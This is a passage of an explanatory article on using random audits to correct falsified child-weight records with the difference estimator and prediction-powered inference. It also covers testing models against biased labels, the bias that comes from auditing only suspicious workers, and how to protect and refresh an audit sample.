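Count an underweight child as 1 and any other child as 0, and subtract the record from the auditors' result. This gives +1 for the 110 children whom the records missed, −1 for the 10 wrongly listed as underweight, and 0 for the other 880. The average is (110 − 10)/1,000, or 0.10, so the records put the underweight rate 10 percentage points too low. Adding this to the rate in all 100,000 records gives 24%:

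corrected rate = rate in all records + average of (truth − record) in the audit

Statisticians call this formula the difference estimator. It is right on average, however bad the records are, because it adds the records once and subtracts them once. The auditors chose their sample at random, so the two terms cancel except for chance differences, leaving the true rate.

The audit alone would also give 24%, since 240 of the 1,000 children were underweight, but the records make the estimate more precise. The standard error of the audit alone depends on how much children's true status varies, and is √(0.24 × 0.76/1,000), or 1.35 points. The standard error of the difference estimator depends instead on how much the records' errors vary. The squared errors average 0.12, and subtracting the square of the mean error (0.01) leaves a variance of 0.11, so the standard error is √(0.11/1,000), or 1.05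 points. Without the 100,000 doubtful records, auditors would have to weigh about 1,660 children, or 660 more, to get the same precision.

The benefit is easier to see when the sample is unusual. Suppose that, by chance, only 120 of the 1,000 children in the sample are recorded as underweight, and the auditors find that 224 are. The audit alone gives 22.4%. The difference estimator adds the 10.4-point gap between the sample's records and the audit to the 14% in the full records, giving 24.4%, which is closer to the truth.

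These figures assume that auditors draw children one by one from the whole district. Visiting 40 centres and weighing 25 children at each would be cheaper but less precise, because false records come in batches. One worker may have invented a whole page. If errors at the same centre had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would rise from 1.05 to about 1.9 points.

### Prediction-powered inference

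Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general form of this calculation. They had machine-learning predictions in mind, but the method only needs a cheap figure for everyone and a true one for a few, so a worker's record can take the place of the prediction. The analyst first calculates the quantity of interest from the cheap figures. The audited cases then show how far errors in those figures have shifted the result, and the analyst removes that shift, which the researchers call the rectifier. For an average, the 95% confidence interval is

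corrected average ± 1.96 × √(variance of the errors/n + variance of the cheap figures/N)

where n is the number of audited cases and N the number of records. The second term hardly matters when N is 100,000, and the interval in the example runs from 21.9% to 26.1%. Someone who trusted the records would calculate an interval from 13.8% to 14.2%, which is much narrower but about 10 points from the truth.

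*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) traces the formula for averages to a 1976 paper on survey sampling, and Angelopoulos and colleagues had already pointed out the connection themselves. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) builds on the same formula. Applying the idea to other quantities, such as medians or regression coefficients, is newer. A ministry could use it to estimate how strongly a child's weight depends on the distance to the nearest centre, even if workers falsify more records in remote villages.

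#### When the records are too poor to help

Bad records don't bias the result, but they can make it less precise. If workers had marked a random 14% of children as underweight, the difference estimator would have a standard error of 1.74 points, worse than the 1.35 from ignoring the records. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight for how much the records count, from 0 (which ignores them) to 1 (which applies the full correction). The best weight is the covariance of truth and record divided by the variance of the record. With the example's actual records, it is about 0.80 and reduces the standard error slightly, to 1.03 points.

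The analyst has to estimate that weight from the same small audit, which adds some error. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated when the benefit outweighs this error. For data that follow a bell curve, the correlation between record and truth has to exceed 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of children audited. This limit is 0.03 for an audit of 1,000 children and 0.24 for an audit of 20. The limit is different for yes-or-no data, but the correlation of 0.65 in the example is well above it.

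*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for how many true measurements a study needs. In the example, reaching a standard error of half a point would take about 4,400 weighings if the records are used and 7,300 if they aren't. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) adapts prediction-powered inference to surveys in which some people count for more than others. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) covers the case where a developer has only the audited sample to train a model on. A model tends to look too accurate when it is tested on the children it was trained on, so Zrnic and Candès split the sample into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others.

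#### One correction for everyone can mislead

Suppose half the centres in the district pay a bonus for low underweight rates, and 24% of children are underweight at both kinds of centre. Workers without the bonus record 20% and workers with it record 8%, so the district's recorded rate is still 14%. Adding the same 10 points to both rates gives 30% without the bonus and 18% with it. The bonus then seems to have cut underweight by 12 points, although it changed only what workers recorded.

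Mozer shows that this bias equals the difference between the two groups' average errors, and that a larger audit does not reduce it. The ministry has to correct each group by its own average error, here 4 points and 16 points. Comparisons between districts also need separate corrections, because a single correction would make the honest districts look worse than they are. Separate corrections are less precise. With 500 audited children in each group, each correction would have a standard error of about 1.5 points.

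None of these methods corrects individual records. About 11,000 of the 86,000 children recorded as healthy are underweight, and the audit identified only 110 of them.

### Testing a model on the same children

The audit can also test a model. Suppose a developer trains a model on the district's other records to identify underweight children, then runs it on the 1,000 children the auditors weighed.

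| Who counted the child as underweight | Children | Flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Both the worker and the auditors | 130 | 112 |
| Only the worker | 10 | 8 |
| Only the auditors | 110 | 22 |

Sensitivity is the share of underweight children a model flags. It is (112 + 8)/140, or 86%, when measured against the records, but (112 + 22)/240, or 56%, when measured against the auditors' weights. The model misses 106 underweight children, but a test against the records would count only 20 misses. That test would also count the 22 correct flags in the last row as false alarms and the 8 wrong flags as successes.

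Developers usually test a model on records they held back from training. If this developer had held back 20,000 records, about 2,800 would be for children recorded as underweight, and the model would flag about 86% of those. The standard error would be only 0.7 points, so the test would look very reliable. Holding back more records would make the 86% more precise but no closer to 56%.

The developer cannot detect the problem with any calculation that uses only the held-back records, because those records list the 110 missed children in the same category as the 750 healthy ones. If every record were true, the developer would see the same records, the same flags and the same 86%.

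Errors that depend on the true category do more harm than purely random ones. In the example, the records are wrong for 46% of underweight children and just over 1% of the others, so the model learns that many underweight children are healthy. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) explains that purely random noise in a measured outcome is less of a threat, because a model can still learn the right answer on average. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) warns that when errors are not random, good results on recorded labels do not guarantee accuracy on the true ones.

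A household survey would narrow the range of possible values for the model's sensitivity but not give an exact figure. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) studies a similar problem in criminal justice, where arrest records miss people who reoffended without being caught. It calculates limits on a model's true performance. Suppose the developer knew from a survey that 24% of children were underweight, and assumed that everyone recorded as underweight really was. A group of 1,000 would then include 100 hidden cases. The model's true sensitivity could be as low as 50% if it flagged none of them, or as high as 92% if it flagged them all. Someone would have to weigh individual children to narrow the range further.

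The audit's estimate is less precise than the incorrect one from the records, because it depends on only 240 underweight children. Its standard error is 3.2 points, so the true sensitivity is probably between 50% and 62%. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends the correction to sensitivity and the false alarm rate. Applied here, its method would compare the model's sensitivity in the audited sample with its sensitivity in the whole district, both measured against the records. This would reduce the standard error to about 2.8 points.

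Even when a model is tested against accurate weights, a flag that led to a timely visit and a recovery looks like a false alarm. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose keeping a group of people whose predictions nobody acts on, and retraining the model on their outcomes. They also calculate how small the group can be, because its members may receive worse care. To retrain its model safely, a nutrition programme would need both a group like this and independent weighing.

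### Why auditing only suspicious workers gives the wrong rate

Auditors with a limited budget prefer to visit workers whose records a supervisor or a model has flagged as suspicious. This finds more false records per visit, but it can make the estimate for the district badly wrong. Suppose the 100,000 invented records come from two groups of workers.

| | Suspicious workers | Other workers | District |
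|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Recorded as underweight | 4% | 16.5% | 14% |
| Truly underweight | 34% | 21.5% | 24% |
| Average error | 30 points | 5 points | 10 points |

Auditors who visited only the suspicious workers would find an error of 30 points. Adding that to the district's 14% would give 44%, which is 20 points too high.

A mixed audit avoids this if the analyst knows each child's chance of selection. Suppose auditors weigh 500 children from each group. A child recorded by a suspicious worker then has a 1 in 40 chance of selection and represents 40 children, while a child from the other group represents 160. In the suspicious workers' group, the auditors find a net 150 children missing from the underweight count, who represent 6,000. In the other group they find 25, who represent 4,000. The total is 10,000 children, or 10% of the district, so the analyst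 correctly adds 10 percentage points to the underweight rate. An analyst who ignored the different chances of selection would add 17.5 points and report 31.5%.

If children wrongly listed as underweight are equally rare in both groups, the mixed audit would find about 185 underweight children recorded as healthy, compared with 110 in a purely random audit. Its standard error would be about the same, at 1.02 points.

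*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) extends prediction-powered inference by making each case's chance of selection proportional to the error expected in it. In the paper's experiments, this could save over 80% of the measurements that a classical analysis needs. If every case has the same chance of selection, the formula becomes ordinary prediction-powered inference.

The savings depend on how good the suspicions are. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor scores can make the estimate very noisy. Suppose each child recorded by a trusted worker has a 1 in 5,000 chance of selection. If auditors find one of these children wrongly recorded as healthy, that child counts as 5,000 children and raises the district's rate by 5 points. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) reduces the problem by dividing by the sum of the weights of the children the auditors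 drew, which introduces a small bias but makes the result more stable. A simpler precaution is to give every child a reasonable minimum chance of selection.

#### How the American tax authority combines the two

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 randomly selected tax returns a year. The IRS uses the results to estimate how much tax people fail to report and to train a model that helps select other returns for targeted audits. It does not use results from the targeted audits for either purpose.

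The researchers used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate other approaches, with 600 audits a year.

| How the simulation chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted amounts only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest predicted amounts, with a 10% random share | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
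| Known chances that rise with the predicted amount | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |

Choosing a small share of audits at random removed more than half of the bias and lost little revenue. Weighting the results by each case's known chance of being audited removed nearly all of the bias, but the estimates varied so much that any one of them could easily be further from the truth than a biased estimate. Henderson and colleagues still consider a guarantee against bias essential for many public uses. A ministry that needs a good figure every year might prefer to focus its audits less on suspicious workers, even though it would find fewer false records.

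#### Children whom auditors cannot weigh

Weighting works only if the analyst knows the chances of selection. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) show in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that every method, including an analysis of the audit alone, gives a biased answer when selection depends on the unknown truth. In the example, suppose the auditors left out 50 of the 110 missed children because they were away that day, perhaps ill. The remaining 950 children would give a correction of only 5.3 points and a rate of about 19%. Returning for those 50 children would improve the estimate more than adding another 50 who are easy to find.

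### Rules for a protected test set

An audited sample stays useful as a test only if nobody has a reason or an opportunity to adjust the records, the weights or the model to fit it.

The children have to be chosen at random, each with a known chance of selection. An outside team should draw the sample after workers have submitted the month's records, so that the workers can't take extra care over the children in it. The team then has to weigh those children within days, before growth hides errors in the recorded weights.

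The audit result should have no consequences for the worker. Official statisticians already make a similar promise to the people who supply their data. UNECE (2009), the United Nations' economic commission for Europe, quotes a UN principle that statistical agencies must use individual data only for statistics. In France, INSEE's *Principle 5* (2023) assures people and companies that the information they give the statistics office will not lead to administrative decisions about them individually. A European rule quoted by the Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia also prohibits using confidential data for administrative, legal or tax purposes. When auditors reweigh a child, the family supplies the data, so a ministry would have to extend the promise explicitly to the worker.

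Auditors should refer a severely malnourished child to a clinic at once, regardless of the promise. The test should use a copy of the record as it stood before their visit. The worker will probably hear about the referral, so that child should not be in a later test.

Someone other than the developer and the programme's managers should keep the audit results. The UK Cabinet Office's *Arrangements for protecting the confidentiality of information used for statistical purposes* (2019) describes a basic version, in which confidential data are kept in a separate part of the network that only a few statistical staff can open. A developer could submit a model to such a team and receive only its score. The team should also limit the number of submissions. If a developer submitted 20 equally good models whose errors were unrelated, luck alone would make the highest-scoring one look about 6 percentage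 points more sensitive than it is.

The team should also regularly replace the children in the audited sample. Repeated testing gradually leaks the old results, and a sample drawn two years ago no longer includes any babies and reflects the incentives of that time.

### Audits that deter and audits that evaluate

A protected sample does little to deter false records, because workers know they won't be punished for what it finds. It is also too small, since auditing 1,000 of 100,000 records gives a false one a 1 in 100 chance of discovery. In the earlier example, a 1 in 20 chance deterred the worker. Matching that in this district would take 5,000 weighings, with penalties for false entries.

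An audit meant to deter misreporting can sometimes also be used for evaluation. If workers know that auditors will check one record in 20 but not which one, they have equal reason to make every record accurate. The audited records then remain typical of the rest, so the correction is still valid. If workers find out which children auditors will weigh, they may record accurate weights only for those children. If the average error among the audited children were then 2 points, the corrected district rate would be 16% instead of 24%.

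Penalties also give workers a reason to influence the audit. A worker who could lose pay might pressure the auditor. The audited weights would then be wrong too, and a model tested on them would again look better than it is.

In the Gujarat pollution experiment, Duflo and colleagues carried out a separate survey to find out whether the plants polluted less, rather than relying on the engineering colleges' rechecks of the auditors' work. At plants under the new system, those rechecks eventually affected the auditors' pay. At plants under the old system, the colleges took the same kind of measurements, but nobody used them to monitor or reward the auditors.

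The IRS, by contrast, keeps its random audits separate when it makes estimates, but still adjusts the tax of people whose returns turn out to be wrong. A health ministry could copy this if it trusted its auditors to resist pressure. Otherwise it would need both protected and deterrent audits, and comparing them would show whether the deterrent auditors were still reporting honestly. If auditors found errors in 12% of records in the protected sample but only 6% in the deterrent audits, the ministry would have good reason to investigate the auditors.

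### When a correction goes stale

A correction is valid only as long as workers keep making the same errors. Suppose a new target leads workers in the invented district to hide another 4% of children, so the recorded rate falls from 14% to 10% while the true rate stays at 24%. If the ministry still adds last year's correction of 10 points, it will report 20% and wrongly announce an improvement. If new scales instead made every record accurate, the records would show 24%, and adding 10 points would give 34%.

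A ministry should therefore measure the error again after any change in bonuses, equipment, the app or the model that workers see. It also needs regular audits to catch unannounced changes. If it spreads 1,000 weighings evenly over a year, each quarterly estimate uses 250 and has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. The true rate would have to change by about 6 points between two quarters to be distinguishable from chance variation, but by only about 3 points between two full years. Poshan Tracker's underweight rate fell by almost 5 points between June 2025 and June 2026, so a yearly audit of 1,000 individually sampled children could probably have shown whether the fall was real.

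Checking after every few weighings would give an earlier warning, but ordinary statistical tests produce too many false alarms when used repeatedly. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) uses a measure of evidence that remains valid however often the results are checked. In one simulation, more and more of the labels were corrupted over time. Combining predictions with a few true labels detected the change much sooner than using the true labels alone. A method that treated every prediction as correct signaled a change even earlier, but before the change it was meant to detect had happened.
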